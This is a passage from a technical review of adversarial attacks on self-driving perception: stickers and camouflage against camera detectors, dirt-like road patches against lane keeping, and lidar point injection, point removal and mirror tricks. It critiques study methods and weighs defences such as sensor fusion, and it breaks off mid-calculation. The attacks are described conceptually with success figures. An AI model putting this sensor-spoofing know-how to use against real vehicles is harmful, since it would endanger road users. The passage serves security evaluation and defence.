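Let x be an image, y its correct label and J(x′, y) the model's loss, a number that rises as the output for an altered image x′ moves away from the correct label. Let N(x) be the set of altered versions that the rules of the test allow. An adversarial example is the allowed version with the highest loss:

x_adv = argmax J(x′, y), over all x′ in N(x).

*Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) uses this maximum loss as one step in a training method. In practice, a search can find a high loss but can't guarantee that it is the highest, so researchers usually call the resulting input adversarial if the model errs on it. In an untargeted test, any wrong answer counts, while a targeted test counts only a particular one, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign.

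For pixels, "allowed" usually means that no value may change by more than a small amount ε:

|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit keeps the correct label the same. If someone completely repaints a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a model that classifies it as a speed limit sign is correct. When ε is small, people cannot see the change. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes adversarial changes in general as imperceptible to human eyes.

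That description doesn't fit changes to physical objects, because someone who can reach only the street cannot alter single pixels, and a camera would not register very faint changes to a sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) therefore allows visible changes, but only on the sign's surface and in printable colours. The researchers made their stickers look like graffiti, which most people ignore. An allowed change is then roughly one that is unlikely to arouse suspicion, which is much harder to measure than a difference in pixel values.

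Tests also differ in what the tester knows about the model. In a white-box test, the tester can use the model's internal parameters to calculate how each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box test, the tester doesn't know the parameters, and commonly computes a pattern on another model and then tries it on the one being tested. A pattern that still works is said to transfer.

### Why small changes can be enough

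A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 150,000 inputs, about as many as a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each between 0 and 1. Every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and every input may change by 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. If the inputs with positive weights rise and those with negative weights fall, all the changes push the score in the same direction:

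150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5.

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is

√150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.004.

If the score is the log-odds of "stop sign", the chosen change shifts it by 1.5, which can lower the model's probability from 68 to 32 per cent. A typical random change shifts the score by 0.004, which changes the probability by about a tenth of a percentage point. The chosen change is 387 times as effective, a factor that equals the square root of the number of inputs and so grows with the resolution of the image. Random camera noise of the same size would practically never match the signs of the weights. A model can therefore do well on the noisy images of a corruption benchmark and still fail on a chosen change that is no larger than the noise.

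Close to a given image, a deep network behaves much like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of the loss. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested how well this approximation works for attacking YOLO, a widely used object detector. YOLO found the stop sign in 30 per cent of their unaltered photographs, many of which showed distant signs. It found the sign in 8 per cent after one step along the signs of the gradient, and in none after many smaller steps. The linear approximation thus accounts for most of the drop, although the changes were large, at up to 51 on the 255-point scale of pixel values.

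The linear picture leaves out how a deep network's gradient changes from one image to the next. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, explain that a common type of network divides the space of images into a very large number of cells and is linear only within each. The gradient in one cell is a poor guide to cells further away, and their own search often needed hundreds or thousands of tiny steps. The linear picture also doesn't explain why a change that suits one network's parameters should mislead a network with different parameters.

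### Surviving a change of view

A car approaching a sign records it at a different size and angle in every frame. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 76 centimetres wide fills 76 pixels at 10 metres and 19 at 40 metres. A dark spot 2 centimetres wide covers two pixels at 10 metres, but only half a pixel at 40 metres, where it blends into its surroundings. Sun and shade alter the colours, printers reproduce them imperfectly, and the camera's own processing may sharpen or compress the image. Any of these changes can make a pattern that depends on exact pixel values ineffective. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that such difficulties led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks were not feasible and posed no threat.

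*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) proposed choosing the pattern by its average effect over many views, a method called expectation over transformation. If t is a randomly drawn change of view, such as a rotation or a different distance, the search maximises

E_t [ J(t(x′), y) ], over all x′ in N(x).

Suppose one pattern raises the loss by 5 in one view out of ten and has no effect in the others, while a second raises it by 1 in all ten. The average increases are 0.5 and 1, so a search that maximizes average loss selects the second pattern, even though the first raises the loss far more in the one view where it works.

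Lu, Sibai and Fabry found that a tiny change could hide a stop sign from a detector in a single image, but that a pattern had to alter the sign considerably to work across views. Averaging over views covers only the views that the designer thought of. Eykholt and colleagues used both artificial transformations and real photographs from different distances and angles, because artificial transformations can miss physical effects.

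### Hiding, inventing and relabelling

A classifier assigns one class to an image that shows mainly one object, so it can only get the class wrong. A detector searches a whole scene, so it can also miss an object or report one that isn't there.

Hiding a stop sign from a detector, inventing one, and relabeling one differ in difficulty. YOLO v2 divides an image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. A pattern that hides a stop sign has to keep the "stop sign" score below the detection threshold in every box. A pattern that invents one has to raise that score above the threshold in only one box. A pattern that relabels one has to leave a box in place and change which class scores highest.

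Tests need different expected outputs for attacks that hide a sign and attacks that invent one. A hidden stop sign may lead a car to cross a junction without stopping, so the tester checks for a missing bounding box. An invented sign may make the car brake unnecessarily, so the tester checks for a box where the street is empty. If a study reports only that a model was "fooled", readers cannot tell which error occurred.

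### The stop-sign dispute

In 2017 two groups of American researchers came to opposite conclusions about altered stop signs. In July, Lu and colleagues reported that a moving camera undoes the effect of the alterations. They printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which corresponds to viewing a full-size sign from several metres away. At 0.5 metres YOLO found 65 per cent of the unaltered prints but only 29 per cent of those altered in many small steps. At 1.5 metres it found 28 per cent of the unaltered prints and 27 per cent of the altered ones.

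The pattern had lost nearly all its effect, though the detector also missed most of the unaltered prints at that distance. Another set of patterns, which Lu and colleagues had computed for a traffic sign classifier, had more effect at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. Distance therefore doesn't always weaken a pattern, but each seemed to work best over a limited range. The group also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" for two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. The group concluded that a car taking a majority vote over its frames would usually make the right decision. However, they had computed each pattern for a single image, without averaging over views.

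Eykholt and colleagues averaged over views. They tested two classifiers, one trained on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added. In the stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the intended wrong class and recognised an unaltered sign from the same position. In the drive-by test, a phone camera recorded the approach from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and the classifier processed every tenth frame. A poster covering the whole sign made the classifier trained on American signs output "speed limit 45" for every image in both tests.

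In October 2017, Lu and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues attributed the difference between these results and the earlier ones to cropping. Eykholt and colleagues had cut out the sign by hand in each image before classifying it, which removes much of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign itself, often places its box slightly off, and also uses the surroundings. But when Eykholt and colleagues tested less exact cropping, the stickers still produced the intended class in 70 per cent of cases on one classifier and 60 per cent on the other. Imprecise boxes therefore explain at most part of the difference. A simpler explanation is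 that nobody had computed these patterns for a detector.

In December both groups reported patterns that did fool detectors. Eykholt's group described theirs in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the October paper's four authors, computed three patterns from videos of approaches to stop signs. The patterns worked reliably when added digitally to new videos, but when printed as signs, two of them fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, which changed the sign most, fooled it more often, though the researchers suggest that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

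Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues gave a fuller reply in 2018 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They added changes in size and position to the averaging and hid stop signs from YOLO v2 at distances of up to 30 feet. The table combines their results with those for the classifiers. For classifiers, the two figures are the shares of images assigned the intended wrong class in the stationary and drive-by tests. For detectors, they are the shares of video frames in which the attack succeeded indoors and outdoors.

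| Change to the stop sign | Model | Stationary or indoors (%) | Drive-by or outdoors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | Classifier, American signs | 100 | 100 |
| Graffiti-like stickers | Classifier, American signs | 67 | – |
| Abstract stickers | Classifier, American signs | 100 | 84.8 |
| Abstract stickers | Classifier, German signs | 80 | 87.5 |
| Poster | YOLO v2 | 85.6 | 72.5 |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 85 | 63.5 |
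| Poster | Faster R-CNN | 85.9 | 40.2 |

The last row is a black-box result, because the group had computed the poster for YOLO v2. The poster transferred fully to the other detector indoors, but its success rate fell by more than half outdoors.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) independently repeated the outdoor sticker test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using the same type of model and the same distances. They measured 60.5 per cent, close to the original 63.5 per cent.

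Lu and colleagues were right that a pattern computed for one image tends to fail when the camera moves. But within the year, new results contradicted their suggestion that physical attacks might therefore have little practical importance. The detector experiments of 2018 still measured only the detector's output, and Eykholt and colleagues listed moving vehicles among the open questions.

### A patch on the road

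Lane keeping depends on a camera in every frame, so there is less time to correct an error than when a sign is misread. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a patch that looks like dirt on the road could mislead a lane-detection network. In the preliminary results, a state-of-the-art lane-keeping system drove out of its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds.

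A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. Covering that distance in 1.3 seconds takes a steady sideways acceleration of only about 1.1 metres per second squared, so the car doesn't have to swerve violently. At 20 metres per second it travels 26 metres in that time, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would be too late. But 1.3 seconds is the fastest result, and it doesn't show how long a typical departure takes or how often the patch fails.

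Unlike in a sign test, Sato and colleagues also had to account for the dependence between consecutive frames. If the system steers 10 centimetres to the left, the next frame shows the patch from a new position, and the next steering command depends on that frame. Only a closed-loop test can therefore show where the car ends up. The group continued this work in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), on automated lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane.

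### Camouflage against several cameras

Unlike a sign, which faces approaching traffic, another car can appear on any side and in two cameras at once. Many current systems merge the camera images before detecting vehicles. A bird's-eye-view model extracts features from each camera, places them on a common overhead map of the surroundings, and detects objects on that map. Since one camera can make up for another, a small sticker on the car may have little effect.

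In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested patterns that cover a whole car. They computed their pattern in the CARLA simulator for BEVFormer-base, a model that merges images from six cameras. They designed it to make the merged features resemble those of the same scene without the car, whereas earlier camouflage was designed to lower a detector's scores. They expected the pattern to transfer to other models because many rely on such merged features.

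In simulation, the camouflage lowered the average precision (AP) of BEVFormer-base for the car from 0.618 with normal paint to 0.191. The pattern also affected models it was not computed for. The AP of a smaller version of BEVFormer fell from 0.721 to 0.285, and that of the smallest from 0.514 to 0.381. Three models that perform a different task, segmenting vehicles on the map, lost about half of their intersection over union. An earlier patch that covers only part of the car lowered the AP of BEVFormer-base only to 0.601.

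All these models had first received extra training on simulated images because they performed poorly on such images without it. BEVFormer-base without this training had an AP of only 0.309 for the normal car, and the camouflage still lowered it to 0.080, so the effect doesn't depend on the extra training.

For the physical test, the group covered a full-size Audi with the printed pattern and recorded it with six cameras arranged as in the nuScenes dataset. They took 150 samples each of the car in normal paint, in their camouflage and in CNCA, an earlier camouflage for single-camera detectors. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of cars detected in normal paint that the model missed in the camouflage.

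| Model | CNCA (%) | New camouflage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 30.0 | 49.6 |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5 | 47.0 |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8 | 64.4 |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0 | 42.1 |

The new camouflage succeeded in an average of 51 per cent of samples across the last three models, which are the black-box cases. That is a large effect for a pattern from a simulator, but the models still detected the car about half the time. With at most 150 samples, a rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by at least 8 percentage points either way, so the lead over CNCA on the last model could be due to chance.

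BEVDet-R50 did worse than the model for which the group had computed the pattern, and it was also the most affected by CNCA. It may simply be sensitive to any unusual paint. The study did not test a car with a random pattern of similar colours and contrast, so it cannot separate the effect of the computed design from the effect of unusual paint on a model trained on ordinary cars. CNCA is only a partial substitute for this control, because it is itself an adversarial pattern.

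Lyu and colleagues also tried simple defences on BEVFormer-base in simulation. Blurring the camera images helped only at the strongest setting, where the AP for the camouflaged car rose from 0.191 to 0.283 and that for the normal car hardly changed. JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, lowered the AP for the camouflaged car to 0.113 at the strongest setting, although the paper's text suggests that severe compression can slightly weaken the attack. Smoothing the merged features harmed detection of both cars. These defences may fail because the camouflage consists of broad shapes that survive the loss of fine detail. Retraining on camouflaged examples worked far better and restored the AP to 0.615, at least against the same camouflage.

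An attack's success on research models is weak evidence that it will work on cars on sale. Wang and colleagues tested sign attacks on commercial vehicles and saw no effect in 28 of 30 tests. Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing among the main gaps in the field.

### What a camera test has to report

An attack's success rate means little without the viewing range. The graffiti-like stickers in the 2017 study produced the intended class from all seven positions at 15 feet or more, but from only three of the eight closer ones. The overall rate of 67 per cent therefore depends on how many near and far positions the testers chose. A report is more useful if it gives the result for each distance and angle.

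It also describes the light, including the time of day, the direction of the sun and the background. Eykholt and colleagues did not control the ambient light in their classifier tests, and Lyu and colleagues list lighting among the factors they have not yet quantified. A pattern that works on an overcast morning may fail in direct sun, when glare hides part of it.

How a per-frame miss rate affects the car depends on how many frames the car processes as it approaches a sign. Suppose a detector misses a sign in 63.5 per cent of frames, as YOLO v2 did outdoors, and the car processes ten frames on the way. If the misses were independent, software that acts on a single detection would register the sign in 99 per cent of approaches, but software that requires detections in more than half of the frames would miss it in about 89 per cent. Real misses are not independent, because they cluster at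 certain distances, so testers need to report which frames failed and how many separate approaches they recorded.

Each test of an altered object needs an unaltered control at the same distance, because detectors also miss ordinary objects. In a separate simulation, Lyu and colleagues measured an AP of 0.333 for the camouflaged car at 25 metres and 0.211 at 40 metres. They attribute the drop to the detector's weakness at long range, but the camouflage could also work better from further away. They report only an overall AP of 0.618 for the normal car, so readers cannot check their explanation.

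Testing random stickers as a control shows whether the adversarial design matters. In the linear example, a random change had almost no effect because it was tiny and its parts cancelled out. Stickers are large enough to cover the letters of a sign, so even random ones can cause errors. If the detector misses a sign in 60 per cent of frames with adversarial stickers and 25 per cent with random stickers of the same size and contrast, the design accounts for 35 percentage points. The errors with random stickers also reveal a weakness, but one that ordinary dirt or vandalism could trigger.

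Finally, the report has to name the exact version of the model and state whether the testers computed the pattern on that version. The same camouflage reduced the AP by 69 per cent on BEVFormer-base and by 26 per cent on the smallest BEVFormer. A software update can change the result just as much, in either direction, and if a pattern stops working after an update, a newly computed one may still work.

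## Attacks on lidar and on combined sensors

A printed pattern that misleads a camera has little effect on lidar, which does not register colours. To mislead a lidar-based detector, an attacker must change the point cloud. The attacker can interfere with the measurement to add false points or suppress real ones, or can place an object in the scene whose shape or surface produces misleading points while the sensor works normally. Developers often combine lidar with cameras so that one sensor can make up for the other's errors, and researchers have also tested this protection.

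### False points, missing points and misleading objects

Point injection adds points where there is no surface to make a nonexistent object appear, and point removal suppresses returning pulses to hide a real one. In both cases, a detector can report exactly what the point cloud contains and still be wrong about the real scene, so a tester has to compare the detector's output with the scene itself.

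When an attack uses a specially shaped object, every lidar point lies on a real surface and the error arises in the detector. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu and colleagues designed objects that could hide a whole car from a detector when placed on the car's roof. The lidar still measured the car, but the extra points changed how the detector interpreted the rest. Such shapes exploit what a model has learned, as stickers on a stop sign do.

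Mirrors mislead the sensor without exploiting any particular model. A lidar assumes that its light travels in a straight line. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, describe a pulse that hits a mirror, continues to another surface and returns by the same route. The sensor then reports a point in the direction of the mirror at the distance

d = d_LM + d_MS,

where d_LM is the distance from lidar to mirror and d_MS the distance from mirror to surface. A shop window 10 metres away that reflects a wall 6 metres from it can thus produce a false wall 16 metres away, inside the shop. If the mirror sends the pulse off in a direction from which nothing returns, the sensor records no point at all. Windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies can do the same by accident.

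Yahia and colleagues mounted an Ouster OS1-128, a 128-beam lidar, on the roof of a test car. When they parked the car 4 metres from a traffic cone with a mirror in between, the cone was missing from the point cloud in every configuration. A wooden board would also have hidden the cone but would have appeared as an obstacle, whereas the mirror left what looked like open road. In another test, the car approached a mirror from about 20 metres at 8 km/h. False points appeared behind the mirror in every trial, and larger mirrors produced denser clusters. Both tests used distances and speeds typical of a car park, so they provide little evidence about faster traffic.

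### Sixty false points

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, examined whether injected points are enough to make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, report an obstacle. They recorded false points indoors with a 16-beam Velodyne VLP-16 and merged them digitally into scans from a 64-beam lidar on streets in Sunnyvale, California. An attack succeeded if Apollo reported an obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of the car.

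Cao and colleagues replayed the recorded points in 100 directions around the car and also tried 100 random patterns of 160 points, but Apollo never reported an obstacle. The false points covered only 8 degrees horizontally, whereas a car 1.8 metres wide fills about 15 degrees at a distance of 7 metres and returns many more points.

The group then used its knowledge of Apollo's model to search for arrangements of points the model would accept. A search that followed the model's gradient often got stuck, and its success rate with 20, 40 or 60 points averaged 18.9 per cent. Starting the search from many positions raised the average to 43.3 per cent. With 60 points, the most the group could inject reliably, the success rate was about 75 per cent. Arrangements that worked in one scan also worked, on average, in more than 75 per cent of the next 15 scans, which cover about a second and a half.

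Apollo could detect 60 false points as a car partly because of how it prepared its data. It flattened the point cloud into an overhead map, losing much of the height information, and then grouped points from the road surface with the false ones. One phantom object made from 20 injected points contained 283 points when Apollo reported it. Cao and colleagues therefore suggested filtering out ground points before detection.

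Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, showed that other detectors share Apollo's problem. They first tried 20 arrangements that had fooled Apollo 5.0, a later version, on two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN, but none worked. They then looked for a weakness common to all three detectors and found one in how the detectors treat hidden objects.

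A car a few metres ahead should return about 2,000 points. If another vehicle stands in front of it, it may return only a few dozen, and a good detector should still report it. The three detectors had learned to report such sparse cars but did not check whether anything was in the way, so they also reported a sparse car on open road, which is physically impossible. Sun and colleagues arranged 60 points like the visible part of a partly hidden car and tested them on about 15,000 scans from the KITTI dataset. The attack used no knowledge of the models, and on average it made the detectors report a car 5 to 8 metres ahead in about 80 per cent of cases.

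Blind replay worked against Apollo 5.0 but not against the other two detectors, so a newer version of the software was not safer in this respect. The comparison with 2019 isn't exact, because Sun and colleagues could reliably inject up to 200 points.

Later studies injected far more points. Zhang and colleagues report that PLA-LiDAR (2023) injected up to 4,200 points and caused false detections in 51 to 98 per cent of cases on PointPillars and SECOND, another early detector. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used electromagnetic interference instead of laser light to add or remove points on five commercial lidars. Zhang and colleagues put the number of points it injected at 16,000.

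The number of points a real car returns falls roughly with the square of its distance. A car that returns 2,000 points at 6 metres returns about 235 at 17.5 metres and 60 at 35 metres. A few thousand false points can therefore imitate a complete car at ordinary following distances, so the attack no longer depends on a detector that accepts a sparse set of points as a car.

### Newer lidars and moving cars

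The VLP-16, a first-generation lidar, fires its pulses in a fixed order. Newer lidars vary the timing and give their pulses a fingerprint that the returning light has to match. Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* reports on tests of both generations by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan. The researchers could inject a chosen pattern, such as the outline of a car, only into first-generation sensors, but they also concealed five real cars from a newer one. This is probably because a false point must pass the sensor's check, while hiding a real object only requires stopping the sensor from recognising its own returning light.

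Most earlier evidence came from stationary sensors at short range. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on cars moving at up to 60 km/h and at distances of up to 110 metres, which a car at that speed covers in 6.6 seconds. Their method for removing points from the lidar's output also worked on lidars with pulse fingerprinting. According to the group's slides, it removed at least 96 per cent of the points within the attacked angles.

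That figure describes the point cloud, and a detector might still find a car from the remaining points. The group also tested removal at night on a closed private road, using a vehicle with a 32-beam Velodyne VLP-32c and Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle travelled at only 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities, so the results at 60 km/h don't show what a complete driving system would do at that speed.

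The table compares the physical studies. A dash means that no figure is given here.

| Study | Sensor | Distance and speed | Criterion for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | VLP-16 indoors; points merged into street recordings | Phantom 2–8 m ahead; stationary sensor | Apollo reports an obstacle | About 75% with 60 points |
| Sun and colleagues | VLP-16; points merged into KITTI | Phantom 5–8 m ahead; recorded scans | Detector reports a car | About 80% with 60 points |
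| Newswise (Irvine and Keio) | First-generation and newer lidars | – | Chosen pattern appears, or real cars disappear | Injection on first generation only; five cars hidden from a newer lidar |
| Jin and colleagues | Five commercial lidars | – | Points appear or disappear | Both effects achieved |
| Sato and colleagues, fast driving | Lidars including some with pulse fingerprinting | Up to 110 m and 60 km/h | Share of points removed within the attacked angles | At least 96% |
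| Yahia and colleagues | Ouster OS1-128 | Cone at 4 m; car parked | Cone missing from the point cloud | All configurations |

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so a higher number doesn't indicate a more dangerous attack. The 75 per cent is the share of recorded scans in which a detector reported a phantom, while the 96 per cent is the share of points that a sensor lost, which is a failure earlier in the chain from sensor to brake.

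False points can also mislead the software that calculates the car's position by matching each scan with earlier ones or a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced position errors of at least 4.2 metres in three such programs. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) cites an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres can be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

### ATLAS: nine detectors under the same attacks

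The physical studies mostly used older detectors that process one scan at a time. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues published ATLAS to test newer detectors under identical conditions. They simulated attacks on the 195 driving sequences, each about 20 seconds long, in the validation set of the Waymo Open Dataset. The twelve attack variants of this data contain more than 460,000 point clouds in total.

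Six variants inject a phantom vehicle. Zhang and colleagues copied the lidar points of real vehicles from other scenes and removed any that an object in the new scene would have hidden. They used three size ranges, from 100–200 points up to 500–1,000. In three variants, the phantom stays at the same position relative to the moving car. In the other three, it stands still like a parked vehicle, and the car approaches until it is 15 to 20 metres away.

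The other six variants remove points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide, centred on a real vehicle. They remove 97 to 100 per cent of the points in sectors of up to 40 degrees and 90 per cent in wider ones, based on measurements by Sato and colleagues.

In each sequence, windows of 32 clean scans alternate with windows of 32 scans in which an attack can take place. At ten scans a second, each window lasts 3.2 seconds, which is long enough to test detectors that combine up to 32 scans. An injection succeeds if the detector reports a box that has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the phantom's box. A removal succeeds if no reported box reaches that IoU with the real vehicle's box.

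The table lists the nine detectors by accuracy on clean data. The injection column refers to the largest phantoms at a fixed position in the world.

| Detector | Scans used | mAP, clean data (%) | Phantom reported (%) | Vehicle missed, 20° removal (%) | Vehicle missed, 60° removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32 | 100 | 77 |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37 | 100 | 68 |
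| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33 | 99 | 74 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45 | 94 | 59 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34 | 100 | 73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37 | 100 | 71 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54 | 99 | 54 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46 | 100 | 53 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50 | 99 | 50 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with better scores on clean data are more resistant to removal attacks but more easily fooled by injection attacks. When they ranked the nine detectors by resistance to each kind of attack, the two rankings were nearly opposite, with an R² of 0.87, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation.

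However, the number of scans seems to matter more than accuracy. DSVT and MSF-8f have almost the same accuracy on clean data, but DSVT uses one scan and reports 37 per cent of the phantoms, while MSF-8f uses eight and reports 54 per cent. Among the five detectors that use a single scan, the rate rises only from 32 to 37 per cent, although their accuracy differs by more than 8 points. Giving CenterPoint four scans instead of one raises the share of phantoms it reports from 32 to 45 per cent and lowers its miss rate at 60 degrees from 77 to 59 per cent.

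Small phantoms, with 100 to 200 points at a fixed position, succeeded much less often, in 14 to 23 per cent of cases. When the phantoms moved along with the car, the largest succeeded in 10 to 39 per cent of cases.

The widest removal sector was less effective than the 20-degree one. It leaves about a tenth of the points, or about 50 on a vehicle that had 500, and the better detectors still find half of the vehicles. The 20-degree variant removes every point in its sector, and all nine detectors miss nearly every target.

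The phantoms barely lower the usual accuracy score. CenterPoint's mAP falls only from 65.7 to 65.2 per cent in the setting where it reports 32 per cent of them. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.7 would still leave at least a fifth of the reported phantoms for most detectors and injection variants.

ATLAS also shows how quickly detectors that combine several scans recover. In the 40-degree removal test, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47 per cent of targets after one attacked scan and about 90 per cent once all four of its scans were affected. With the first clean scan, its miss rate fell to about 15 per cent, although the other three scans it was combining were still affected. PTT's miss rate likewise fell from about 85 to 10 per cent. These detectors evidently rely mainly on the newest scan, which helps them recover but also lets a single attacked scan cause many of the misses.

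### Do pasted training objects cause the weakness?

Developers often train lidar detectors on scans with vehicle points pasted in from other recordings, so that each scan contains more examples to learn from. The resulting scene may be physically impossible, for instance if a pasted car is behind a wall but remains fully visible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on such scenes teaches detectors to accept inserted objects, since an injected phantom is also a set of vehicle points that doesn't belong in the scene.

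The explanation is plausible, but they tested it only indirectly. Their other candidate explanation was memory, because a false object in a detector's memory could affect later results. They therefore added a memory module to PHiM that predicts which parts of the surroundings should be occupied, compares that prediction with the measurement and filters out doubtful points before detection.

The module helped a little against removal, lowering the miss rate at 60 degrees from 86.8 to 82.3 per cent. Against injection, it made PHiM worse in five of six variants. The largest increase was from 24.4 to 30.2 per cent, and the average increase over all six was 2.4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues argue that accumulated errors are unlikely to explain this increase, since the module works within a single scan. They take the increase as support for the explanation based on training.

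But ruling out one cause doesn't establish the other. The module also raised PHiM's accuracy on clean data from 49.0 to 54.3 per cent, so it may have made the detector better at finding anything that resembles a vehicle, including phantoms. And because the module links neighbouring sectors of the same scan, the experiment provides little evidence about detectors that retain information from earlier scans, which are the most vulnerable in the main test. ATLAS doesn't include the direct test, which would be to train one detector twice, with and without pasted objects, and attack both versions.

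The benchmark has other limits. Its attacks are simulated, and Zhang and colleagues name tests with real equipment as the next step. The nine detectors are also not all independent, because MSF-4f, MSF-8f and PTT take their first proposals from CenterPoint-4f. A weakness in that model can therefore affect four rows of the table.

The criterion for removal doesn't require the detector to have correctly detected the vehicle in the unaltered scan, so it may also count vehicles that the detector would have missed anyway. A graph shows the miss rate starting at zero just before the attack, which would answer this objection if the zero was measured. But the benchmark records targets only for attacked scans, so the rate before the attack may be zero by definition.

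The IoU requirement of 0.7 is also strict. For a vehicle 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, a box of the right size fails if it is 32 centimetres too far to one side. A real vehicle reported that far off counts as missed, although the planning software could still avoid it. The effect is the opposite for phantoms, because a box that far off counts as a failed attack but could still make the car brake. The removal rates also leave out scans in which the simulated attack did not fire or lost its target, so they overstate how continuously a vehicle would stay hidden.

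### Early and late fusion

Software can combine camera and lidar at different stages. Khan and colleagues distinguish two main designs. In early fusion, the software aligns the lidar points with the camera image and combines the data, or features extracted from it, before it detects any objects. The model can then learn how the two sensors relate, but the alignment has to be precise. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares their lists of objects. It treats a lidar box b_L and a camera box b_C as the same object if

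IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ,

where Proj(b_L) is the outline of the lidar box in the camera image and τ is a threshold.

Late fusion also needs a rule for objects that only one sensor reports. Suppose an attack makes the lidar detector report a phantom car in 50 per cent of scans, while the unattacked camera detector reports a car there in 1 per cent. If the errors are independent, software that requires both sensors to agree accepts the phantom in 0.5 per cent of cases, while software that accepts either report does so in about 50 per cent. Now suppose an attack hides a real car from the lidar detector in 77 per cent of scans and the camera detector misses it in 5 per cent. Software that requires agreement misses the car in 78 per cent of cases, and software that accepts either report misses it in 4 per cent. Neither rule protects against both attacks, so the software has to weigh how much to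 trust each sensor in the given situation.

In early fusion, the model must learn that weighing during training, with no guarantee that it will learn to discount a sensor. LoGoNet, one of the nine detectors in ATLAS, combines camera and lidar features. Zhang and colleagues altered only the lidar data, so the cameras continued to show the real street. LoGoNet detected 37 per cent of the largest fixed-position phantoms, more than CenterPoint, which used only lidar. The camera images also showed every vehicle that disappeared from the point cloud, but LoGoNet missed 68 per cent of these vehicles in the 60-degree test and practically all of them at 20 degrees.

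LoGoNet's design helps explain these failures. It uses lidar points to decide where in the image to look, then adds image details to candidate objects already found in the lidar data. If the points are missing, it cannot use much of the image information. It was designed to improve accuracy and has no built-in check for contradictions between the sensors. One detector cannot represent all fusion systems, but this one shows that an error can occur even when a second sensor has a clear view of the scene.

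### Attacks that suit both sensors

A contradiction between sensors can reveal an attack on one of them, so some studies make the false information consistent across sensors. Khan and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues on objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar at the same time and so evade checks that rely on redundancy. The calculation above doesn't apply to such an object because it assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If the object misleads the camera in the same frames as the lidar, adding the camera doesn't reduce the failure rate.

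Hallyburton and colleagues designed lidar attacks that are consistent with the camera image. A camera measures direction but not distance, so a box around a car in the image corresponds to a widening pyramid of space, called a frustum. Lidar points anywhere in the frustum fall inside the box when the software projects them onto the image. The camera image seems to confirm the false object because there is a real car in that direction.

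Size limits how far such a phantom can be from the real car. Suppose the real car is straight ahead at 40 metres, and injected points form a car of the same size at 30 metres. The outline of the nearer car in the image is a third wider and a third higher. The smaller box lies inside the larger one, so the IoU is

(30 / 40)² ≈ 0.56,

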